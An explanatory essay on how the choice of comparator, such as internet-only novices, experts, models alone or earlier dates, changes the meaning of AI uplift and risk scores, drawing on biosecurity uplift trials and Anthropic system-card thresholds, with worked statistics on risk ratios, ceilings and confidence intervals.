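# How the choice of comparator sets the meaning of AI capability and risk scores

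## What a comparator is and how it turns a score into a claim

A comparator is whatever someone measures a result against. In evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI), it may be a group of people working without the system, a group of experts, another model, a less skilled attacker or the state of the world at an earlier date. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these evaluations to find out what an AI system can do and what harm it could cause. They usually report the result as a comparison, such as that a model gave people "2.5 times uplift", did "better than 94% of experts" or let through 1% of attacks. Uplift is the change in what people achieve when they get an AI system, relative to a stated alternative. Changing the alternative changes the uplift, even if the system and every answer on the test stay the same.

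Decisions depend on these scores, so anyone acting on one needs to know what it was compared with. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that leading developers have tied their own safety commitments to thresholds in evaluation results. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, randomly assigns who gets the thing being tested.)

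### One study with three comparators

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help people with little or no biology experience do hard biology tasks on a computer. The tasks are "dual-use" because the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. In one condition, participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other, they could use the web but no LLM, and had to search through Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries.

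Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) also had expert scores, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of those four. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

These are three claims about one set of results, and they bear on different worries.

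The comparison with internet-only novices shows what happens when an untrained person gets access to these tools. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the novices with LLMs still failed most of the time. (The 4.16 is a ratio of odds; the accuracies differ by a factor of roughly three and a half.) Five percent is also close to what guessing would earn. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting in virus laboratories, asks participants to pick out every correct statement from a list. Random guessing would get a four-statement question entirely right about 6% of the time and a five-statement question about 3% of the time. The internet-only novices scored 5.1% on VCT and the novices with LLMs 27.7%, which looks more like a move from almost no skill to some than a multiplication of existing skill.

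The comparison with experts tests whether lacking scarce training still holds people back. On VCT, the experts scored 22.2%, below the novices with LLMs. The novices also led on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), 41.3% to 31.0%. But the experts led 32.5% to 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers general molecular biology technique.

The comparison with the models alone shows what the human contributes, and on several tests the contribution was negative. The models' standalone score on MBCT was 49.2%, so a novice could apparently have nearly doubled their score by handing in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were not getting the best out of the models. If so, the 4.16 figure understates how much access could help someone who uses the models well. The result also depends on whether "the models" means the average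 one or the best one. On HPCT, the novices with LLMs tied with the average model (41.3% against 41.1%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions of which the participants took 18, they scored 27.8%, against 10.7% for the average model and 21.1% for the best.

These results come from two small cohorts. One had 47 members with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, and each typically did a single long coding task. The other had ten members, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who did all the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, so the wins over experts come from these ten people. Some participants in both cohorts had also evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so "novice" here means new to biology but not always new to AI.

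### Better than experts, on what terms

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long, but could stop early if they had made no progress since their last half-hourly checkpoint.

This leaves open how much of the novices' lead came from the LLMs and how much from the longer time limit. The internet-only novices also had 90 minutes, and their scores hardly changed during a session, so time alone does not bring novices to expert level. But on HPCT, the scores of novices with LLMs kept improving over the session, so some of their lead may depend on the extra time. The study doesn't report how experts would score with 90 minutes. Participants submitted a best guess every 30 minutes, though, so an analyst could partly correct for the difference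 by comparing the novices' 30-minute scores with the experts' final scores.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since the experts had training but no LLM and the novices had an LLM but no training. The result shows that a novice with an LLM can outscore an expert without one. Nobody measured experts with LLMs, so the result doesn't show that training stops mattering once everyone has the tool, which would be the more important finding for many security questions.

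A careful version of the claim is that, on VCT and HPCT, ten people without biology training, with LLMs and up to 90 minutes a question, scored higher than experts who had at most 30 minutes and no LLM. That is still a striking result, but Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, opens its public summary with a broader claim. It writes that years of study in biology can sometimes "be approximated in hours with an LLM", and it leaves the experts' time limit out of the summary.

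### Why an effect is always a contrast

A better design could equalise the time, but it would still need a comparator, because "the effect of this AI system" has no definite meaning without a named alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, made this point about causes in general: "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". He argued that even the statement that A causes B almost always implies a comparison with some other condition, which includes the absence of A.

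Holland set this out using potential outcomes, a framework he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take one person and one set of questions. Before the person starts, there is a score they would get with the LLM, call it Y_t (t for treatment), and a score they would get in the control condition, Y_c. The effect of the LLM on this person is the difference:

Y_t − Y_c

The effect of an LLM is defined relative to a control condition. Suppose a novice would correctly answer three questions out of ten with an LLM, one with web search, none from memory and four with a virologist on the phone. The LLM's effect on this novice is then plus two questions compared with web search, plus three compared with memory and minus one compared with the virologist, and all three figures are correct.

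Nobody can observe both scores, because a person can answer the same questions for the first time only once. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect across a group instead of the effect on one person. Some people work under one condition and others under the alternative. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the average effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), provided that the groups are otherwise alike. Random assignment is the usual way to make them alike.

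With only ten people in the non-science cohort, Zhang and colleagues instead had each person alternate between the two conditions from one task to the next. This removes differences in ability between groups, since everyone serves in both, but it assumes what Holland calls causal transience, meaning that what a person did under one condition doesn't affect how they do later under the other. A participant who learns some virology from an LLM on Monday may use it on an internet-only question on Tuesday. If that happened, the control scores are a little too high and the measured effect is a little too small.

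The materials given to a control group can make an effect disappear. On the Long-Form Virology benchmark, a multi-step design problem with a 13-hour limit, participants in both conditions received the key scientific paper behind the task. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because participants who had the paper didn't need to search the literature, where an LLM would have helped most. This is a sensible guess. If it is right, LLMs help a good deal compared with the web alone but hardly at all compared with the web plus the right paper, and an evaluator has to decide which of those a real novice would have.

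Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study is designed to estimate its estimand. To state one, an evaluator has to specify the people, the task and the alternative. For the main comparison here, the estimand is roughly the average change in accuracy on these eight benchmarks when people new to biology work with the LLMs of mid-2025 instead of the web alone, within the set time limits. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they have had practice. A trial estimates how well users do today, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know how well they will do later.

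### Control groups and baselines

Paskov and colleagues spoke to 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. They distinguish between a control group and a baseline, terms that reports on AI often use interchangeably. A control group is the comparison group inside one study, used to identify a causal effect. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting results across studies or over time, and a human baseline is based on what people can currently do.

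By these definitions, the internet-only novices of Zhang and colleagues are a control group, the experts are a human baseline, and the scores of the models alone are also a baseline. The novices in the two conditions came from the same pool, did the same kind of work under the same rules, and differed by design only in whether they had LLMs. The design therefore supports the causal claim that LLMs raised novices' accuracy. The experts were different people with a different time limit, and expertise was not randomly assigned, so "novices with LLMs beat experts" only describes two sets of scores. Any difference between the two situations may account for part of the gap.

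Studies use the term "control group" for different conditions. Interviewees described some studies in which control participants had only basic web search or other non-AI tools, and others in which they could consult human experts or use rival software. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete long before GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to some earlier tool. In the interviewee's words, "it's always relative to something". Two trials of the same model can therefore report different "uplift" only because their control groups had different software.

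A different weakness of baselines is that they become outdated. Free models improve and ordinary software absorbs AI features, so a two-year-old baseline no longer describes what people can do without the new system. Researchers cannot easily refresh it, because a trial with human participants needs new recruits every time, whereas a computer can rerun a benchmark overnight. But constant updating also has a drawback, which one interviewee compared to the frog in slowly heating water. If the baseline moves up with every release, each step looks small and nobody notices how far the absolute level has risen.

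### The kinds of comparator

Most comparators in AI evaluation belong to one of six kinds.

| Comparator | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | How much does the system contribute in total? | Whether it beats what people already have |
| The usual tool | How much does it add to current practice? | How much current practice already makes possible |
| People | Does it match a stated group at a stated task? | How other people, or the same people on better terms, would do |
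| Another model | Is this system more capable than that one? | Whether either is capable enough to matter |
| A weaker attacker | How much more does a stronger attacker achieve? | What an attacker stronger than both would achieve |
| An earlier date | What has changed since then? | Which of the changes since then is responsible |

The line between "no tool" and "the usual tool" shifts over time. Ten years ago, a group with web access and no LLM would have represented ordinary practice. When Zhang and colleagues ran their study, they had to tell participants how to avoid the AI answers at the top of a search page, which suggests that "internet only" had by then become an artificial condition. An internet-only group still works as a control, but it represents a world without LLMs. That is the right alternative for some questions, but not for deciding whether to release one more model.

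The date of the models tested matters even within a single line of work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents a laboratory trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 AI compared with the internet alone. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the trial's most demanding measure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them with a 2026 model that got both right. The trial's result still holds for the models it tested, but it was out of date as a claim about "AI" within about a year.

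The weaker attacker is a comparator used in tests of safeguards, the measures developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals they judge the attackers to have achieved. A 1% rate against a fixed list of old tricks is a very different finding from a 1% rate against people who have studied the defence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with LLMs gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Most of them were not skilled attackers, so there is little reason to expect the same safeguards to stop people who are. If the safeguards had stopped these participants, that would have been only weak evidence that they would stop anyone more determined.

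### Beating nothing and beating current practice

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. The standard reference on it is *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of a guideline drawn up jointly with European and Japanese regulators. In a placebo-controlled trial, some patients receive a dummy treatment that looks like the drug but doesn't contain it, and the difference between the groups measures the drug's total effect. In an active-control trial, the comparison group receives an existing drug that works, so the difference measures only how the new drug compares with the old one. A drug can therefore beat a placebo and show no advantage over an existing drug without the two results contradicting each other.

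The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose novices get 5% of questions right with the web, 17% with a chatbot they already use and 20% with a new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points relative to the web and 3 relative to the chatbot. The 15-point gain describes what AI as a whole has done for novices, and the 3-point gain describes what this release would change. The 3-point gain is also harder to detect. FDA notes that the expected gap between two active drugs is always narrower than the gap between a drug and a placebo, so a trial needs more patients to show that a drug is better than another active drug. Uplift trials already struggle to recruit, which may be one reason to prefer a control group without AI.

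The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because there is no dummy LLM. Participants always know whether they have an LLM, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. In the drug guideline's terms, an internet-only group is a no-treatment control, which FDA considers suitable mainly when blinding is impractical and the outcome is objective. Scored answers to biology questions are fairly objective, but participants' reports of how confident they felt or how much they felt helped are not.

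Two of the guideline's warnings also apply to AI scores. The first is that beating an active control shows true superiority only if the patients on the older drug took it at an appropriate dose and schedule, since almost anything can beat a good drug given at too low a dose. A comparison with an expert who had 15 minutes and no LLM may be unfair in the same way.

A tie between two drugs is also ambiguous, because it can mean that both worked or that neither did. FDA calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity", and a trial without it can make a useless drug look as good as the standard one. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the internet-only group and the LLM group both scored zero on a coding task called Evasion. A task too hard for everyone in both groups can't show a modest benefit from the LLM even if there is one, so reporting this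 result as "no uplift" would be misleading.

The guideline's remedy is a trial in which one group gets a placebo, one an established drug and one the new drug. An AI version would compare people who have only the web, people who also have a model already on the market and people who have the new model instead. It would measure both the total effect and the added effect, and the gap between the first two groups would show whether the test can detect a difference. If people with the older model do no better than people with only the web, a tie between the two models is no evidence that the new one is harmless.

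## Turning two rates into one number

A trial gives the evaluator two success rates, p₁ for people who had the AI system and p₀ for the control group. People who set thresholds or write headlines usually want a single figure, and there are three common ways to calculate one.

- Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often death. Here it means the chance of succeeding at the task, and "odds" means the number of successes per failure.

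Suppose 60% of people succeed with a model and 25% with the web alone. The risk ratio is 2.4 and the risk difference is 35 percentage points. There are 1.5 successes for every failure with the model and one for every three failures without it, so the odds ratio is 4.5. Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, which makes the effect look larger than it is. The mistake is harmless when success is rare (a rise from 1% to 2% has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02) but serious when success is common.

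All three figures depend on the control group, but to different degrees. In the table below, the success rate for people with the model stays at 60%.

| Control group's rate | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Largest possible risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 50 points | 13.5 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 35 points | 4.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 10 points | 1.5 | 2 |

The same model could therefore earn "6 times" in one report and "1.2 times" in another.

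The risk ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If a model raises someone's success rate on one step of a procedure from 90% to 99%, the success rate rises by a factor of only 1.1, but the failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was. If the procedure has 18 independent steps like this and all must succeed, the chance of completing it rises from 15% to 83%, so the effect on the whole task can be large even when the success ratio on each step is near 1.

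### The ceiling on a ratio

The last column of the table follows from the fact that p₁ can't exceed 1, so the risk ratio p₁ / p₀ is at most 1 / p₀. However good the model is, the ratio can reach a threshold of T only if the control group's rate, p₀, is at most 1 / T. That limit is 50% for a threshold of 2, about 36% for 2.8 and 20% for 5.

The risk difference also has a ceiling of 1 − p₀. The odds ratio has no ceiling, because the odds grow without limit as p₁ approaches 100%.

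Even if nobody rigs a trial, more time, better-qualified participants or an easier task will tend to raise the control group's score, which leaves less room for a model to improve on it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which some participants had Claude, the company's model, and others had only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. The tasks were basic and there were only eight participants, so Anthropic is right to treat the result as weak evidence either way.

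### A threshold above the ceiling

Anthropic's best-known uplift trial shows how the ceiling can affect a fixed threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the test report a developer publishes when it releases a model), Anthropic (2025) described a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

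The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Before judging the risk, it had set two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and released it with stricter safeguards.

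With the controls at 25%, the largest possible ratio was 4, so the uplift would have fallen short of 5 even if Opus 4 had given every participant a perfect plan.

The alternative criterion for "significant additional risk" may not have helped, because Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define "raw uplift". If it means the difference between the two scores, the largest possible gain was 75 points, so the threshold of 0.8 was also out of reach. If it means the assisted group's own score, 80% would have been enough, which is only 3.2 times the unassisted group's score.

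The lower line was achievable, since it required an assisted score of 70%, only seven points above what people with Opus 4 scored. The result also looks larger as a share of the possible improvement than "2.53 against a line of 5" suggests, because the Opus 4 group gained 38 of the 75 points between the controls' score and 100%.

I suspect the trouble comes from moving a threshold from one setting to another.

 

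Anthropic took its thresholds from an analysis of the real threat, where an untrained group's chance of success is presumably tiny and a fivefold rise, say from 1% to 5%, is quite possible. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks, and said it kept a similar threshold for the written test to be conservative. That makes sense for the lower threshold, which a model will probably cross sooner in a written test than in a real attack. The upper threshold is harder to cross in the written test, because web users already earned a quarter of the marks, which leaves room for at most a fourfold rise.

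None of this changed the 2025 decision, which depended on the lower line. But the figures are average marks, and a plan with 63% of the marks is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one with 25%. Every participant made critical failures, so if success means a plan without any, both groups had a success rate of zero. The risk difference is then zero and the risk ratio is undefined.

### Small groups and rare successes

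A ratio from a trial is an estimate, and a small trial leaves a wide range of true values that would fit the data. Statisticians usually work out this range on a logarithmic scale. If a of the n₁ people with the model succeed, and c of the n₀ controls, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

To get a 95% interval, multiply and divide the ratio by e raised to 1.96 times that standard error.

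If six of ten people succeed with the model and two of ten succeed without it, the ratio is 3. The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10), or 0.68, so the 95% interval is found by dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 3.8. It runs from 0.8 to 11.4, which covers both a model that slightly reduces success and one that multiplies it elevenfold. One more success among the controls would lower the ratio to 2, and one fewer would raise it to 6.

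With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 2.0 and 4.6. But large groups don't help much if success is rare. If six of 100 people succeed in one group and two of 100 in the other, the ratio is again 3, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 14.5, wider than in the trial with ten people per group. The terms 1/a and 1/c dominate the formula, so the interval's width depends mostly on the number of successes, especially in the group with fewer. This is one reason for the wide interval in Active Site's laboratory trial.

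The risk difference is more informative here. For six successes in 100 against two in 100, it is 4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −1 to 9. We can't tell from the trial whether the model multiplies success by ten, but the model is unlikely to add much more than nine points on this task.

Anthropic's planning trial used average scores, which need a slightly different formula, and its reported scores were 25% ± 13% for the controls and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't say what the ± stands for, and the answer matters a good deal:

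| If ± 13% is | Approximate 95% interval for the 2.5-fold uplift |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants (nine per group) | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| A 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.5 |

These are rough calculations, and groups this small would justify somewhat wider intervals. All three intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below the lower line, and Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 was justified. Its conclusion that Sonnet 4 fell short is less secure, because the interval for Sonnet 4 ends at about 2.5 on the first reading but reaches 3.0 on the second.

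*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites this trial as one that can provide valuable information but may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine its method. An undefined ± is a small example of this problem.

### How Anthropic changed the test

Anthropic's later system cards moved away from a ratio. The first of these changes followed a very near miss.

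For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (November 2025) reported a different trial, aimed at a higher level of danger. People with PhD-level expertise had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered in advance that it would treat either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the assisted group as a signal of concern. People with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, an uplift of 1.97, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

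The reported uplift implies a control score of about 0.34, so an assisted score of 0.68 would have crossed the threshold. In the earlier trial of Opus 4 on this task, the implied control score was about 0.27. Anthropic attributed the higher control score in the Opus 4.5 trial to participants having four days instead of two. Dividing the Opus 4.5 assisted score by the Opus 4 control score would have given an uplift of 2.4. That figure would have credited the model with the effect of the two extra days, so Anthropic was right to use each trial's own controls.

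Even so, the ratio doesn't capture all of the change between the two models. It rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference between the assisted and control scores grew from about 22 points to 33.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (February 2026) no longer mentioned the twofold threshold for this trial. It also tightened the other criterion from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, because, it said, this better represents the obstacles people meet when carrying out a protocol. The assisted group averaged 6.6 critical failures. Anthropic now gave the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61, down from the 0.668 it had reported earlier. That revision is several times larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and the twofold threshold, which suggests that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little.

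In a separate trial reported in the same card, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs wrote plans for novel biological work. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the controls. Anthropic had set a threshold that required a significant difference and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The graders broadly judged no plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the doubled score did not meet the threshold.

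Anthropic (April 2026) reported that people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old criterion of fewer than 4.5 but was well short of the new, tighter one. Anthropic had changed the criterion before publishing this result, and had given a reason. But a reader who compares only the verdicts would miss that the model had passed a threshold Anthropic once called an important signal.

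A limit on the assisted group's failures has no ceiling problem, because a strong control group can't put it out of reach. But the criterion no longer depends on the control group, so a model could meet it while adding nothing if experts with only the web also made fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The control group is still needed to show whether the model made the difference, and in the Mythos Preview trial it had only six members.

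Anthropic then dropped the protocol trial from its list of evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (June 2026) instead compared teams of general biologists with teams of specialists, all of whom had the model. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Three teams on each side are too few for the result to be more than suggestive.

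By September 2026, Anthropic defined its higher biological threshold as the ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, without using an uplift ratio. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and most grades are defined by a comparator. A 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 1 is comparable to a junior specialist, a 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and a 4 to a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. This scale is easier to connect to a threat than "2.53 times", but it relies on each expert's judgement of what a specialist would have contributed.

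It also ties the decision less closely to a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the card for the next model. Graders cited in the card estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier one. Mowshowitz agreed that the newer model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have done so. A fixed ratio at least specifies what result would cross the threshold, provided that the control group scores low enough for that ratio to be possible.

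### Relative or absolute

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that when AI adds to an existing danger, evaluators should express the increase in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a country had 100,000 deaths a year from heart attacks and one from sharks, the first increase would mean 5,000 more deaths a year, and the second would mean one more every 20 years.

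Absolute figures also let a decision-maker compare different dangers. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company can set the same limit on expected deaths for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and so allocate its safety effort consistently. Other industries already use absolute limits. US aviation guidance, for example, limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

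Ratios may transfer better than differences from a trial to the real world. In the earlier example, a model raises success from 25% to 60%. If real attackers succeed 0.1% of the time without the model, adding the trial's 35 percentage points would give them a 35.1% chance, which is absurd. Multiplying by the trial's ratio of 2.4 gives 0.24%, which is at least believable. In medicine, too, relative effects often vary less between groups of patients than absolute effects do, so doctors commonly apply a trial's ratio to their own patient's starting risk.

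The same method can convert an uplift ratio into an absolute increase:

added risk = p₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

Here p₀ is the success rate in the real setting. With a ratio of 2.4, the added risk is 0.14 percentage points if p₀ is 0.1%, and 1.4 points if p₀ is 1%. The trial gives only the ratio, so p₀ has to be estimated from other data, and there is little of it for rare attacks. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating risks from AI is extremely hard, and for now they recommend that companies rely mainly on thresholds for what models can do.

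It is also far from certain that a ratio measured in one group will hold in another. For people who already succeed half the time, a risk ratio of 2.4 predicts an impossible success rate of 120%. The odds ratio never predicts a rate above 100%, and for the same people it predicts 82%. But for the attackers who start at 0.1%, it predicts about 0.45%, nearly twice what the risk ratio does, and the trial can't show which is right. Both predictions could be far too high if the main obstacle is laboratory skill or getting materials, since a better written plan would then change little.

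## Choosing the control group in trials of AI help with biology

Researchers can find out how far a lack of laboratory skill holds people back by having them do the work in a laboratory instead of writing a plan for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, both groups worked with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

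Two other trials made the same basic comparison. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) had 100 people write answers to biology tasks, half of them with GPT-4's help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and five did not.

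All three control groups were "internet-only", but their members had different backgrounds, tools and time limits, so the three results answer different questions.

### Who takes part

Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. According to Hong and colleagues, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biology-related fields. "Novice" here means new to lab work, and many participants presumably knew a fair amount of biology.

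OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The students were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Random assignment doesn't make either group resemble the people the evaluator is worried about. Researchers can't recruit would-be attackers, so they rely on stand-ins such as students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints, as Paskov and colleagues heard in their 16 interviews. A student paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone committed to a cause.

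People also differ in their skill with AI. One interviewee expected a person who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave all participants a four-hour lesson on using LLMs before random assignment, so the lesson can't explain a difference between the groups. It may not have been enough, though, as 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, which could have been useful in a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task where they tested this.

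### What the control group may use

Anthropic's reason for using an internet-only control is that AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative". For most people that is the internet, but the trial's designer still has to decide which parts of it participants can use.

In Active Site's trial, both the control group and the LLM group could use search engines, scientific papers, online textbooks and YouTube. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The control group therefore represents someone who can look up almost anything but can't ask other people for help.

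A real novice could post a question online or email a lecturer with a plausible story. Other people are the closest alternative to a chatbot because they can also answer follow-up questions. If participants can't ask them, the measured uplift may be larger than it would be outside the trial. The designer could instead let both groups use forums and messaging, and access to the models would still be the only planned difference between them. But then a control participant could ask a friend who has a chatbot.

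The control group's access to video sites also made this a demanding comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey manual technique better than text. The same models might have looked more useful against a control group limited to written sources.

At Los Alamos, participants in both groups could get help from an expert when they were stuck. This let the researchers watch people attempt more of the procedure, but it also meant the controls had occasional expert advice as well as the internet. The controls completed most of the procedure, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the controls' success rate as the true rate for people without AI.

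OpenAI's two cohorts also used different versions of GPT-4. Only the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. In effect, OpenAI ran two trials, each with its own control group.

| Trial | What the controls had | What a difference between the groups would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The web, without AI or anyone to ask | What mid-2025 models add for bench novices working alone in an equipped laboratory |
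| OpenAI, experts | The web and their own training | What GPT-4 without refusals adds to PhD biologists' written answers |
| OpenAI, students | The web and some university biology | What ordinary GPT-4 adds to students' written answers |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | The web without AI, and an expert when stuck | What o1 adds for beginners who already have some expert help |

None of these trials had a group using an older model, so none can show what a newer model adds beyond an older one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A separate group for that model would still need enough people to give a useful estimate.

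### Keeping AI out of the control group

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI can reach a control group. Contamination is when control participants use the kind of AI being tested. Spillover is when its influence reaches them indirectly, for example because someone in the AI group passes on a tip. One of their interviewees expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, while patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug.

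As precautions, Active Site supplied the participants' laptops and phones, used firewalls on the devices and the network to block every LLM tool the researchers knew of, and had the two groups work in separate spaces. It also barred participants from studying the tasks at home, but couldn't enforce that rule with a firewall.

In exit surveys, four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Hong and colleagues report that excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

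A rough calculation shows why four people make little difference. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, then

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

About 5% of the controls (four out of 76) used AI. If they had gained its full benefit, a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as about 9.5. The real loss was probably smaller, since the four used AI only occasionally. Heavier contamination would matter a great deal. If AI doubles success from 10% to 20% but a third of the controls secretly use it, the control group's success rate rises to about 13% and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

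The figure of four depends on people admitting that they broke the rules, so it is better read as a minimum. To address this, interviewees suggested monitoring what controls do, or offering an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can confess without penalty so that analysts can exclude their data. Several interviewees thought it more important to give people a reason to comply. This conflicts with paying participants for good results, which makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the controls a reason to cheat.

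Excluding rule-breakers can also distort the comparison. People who cheat may be more determined than those who don't, so removing them from only one group can make the two groups less alike. The safest practice is to report the results both with and without the rule-breakers, as Hong and colleagues did.

Control participants may see AI output even if they follow every rule, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. OpenAI published its study in January 2024, a few months before Google made these answers generally available in the US. By 2025, researchers had to remove such answers. Active Site blocked them with firewalls, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to search in a way that avoided them. Neither method can remove chatbot-written web pages posted under ordinary titles.

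Leaving AI answers in the control group's search results makes the control group more realistic, but the trial then measures what a full chatbot adds to a search engine that already contains some AI. That may be what a company needs to know before a release, but the figure is not comparable with one from a trial that blocked the AI answers.

An evaluator could also define the control by date, for instance as "2023-level online resources". Every later model would then be compared with what a person could find online in 2023, so the reference point wouldn't rise with each release or shift as search engines change. However, researchers can't fully recreate the web of 2023. They can block today's AI tools, but papers and videos published since then will still be there unless someone filters them out.

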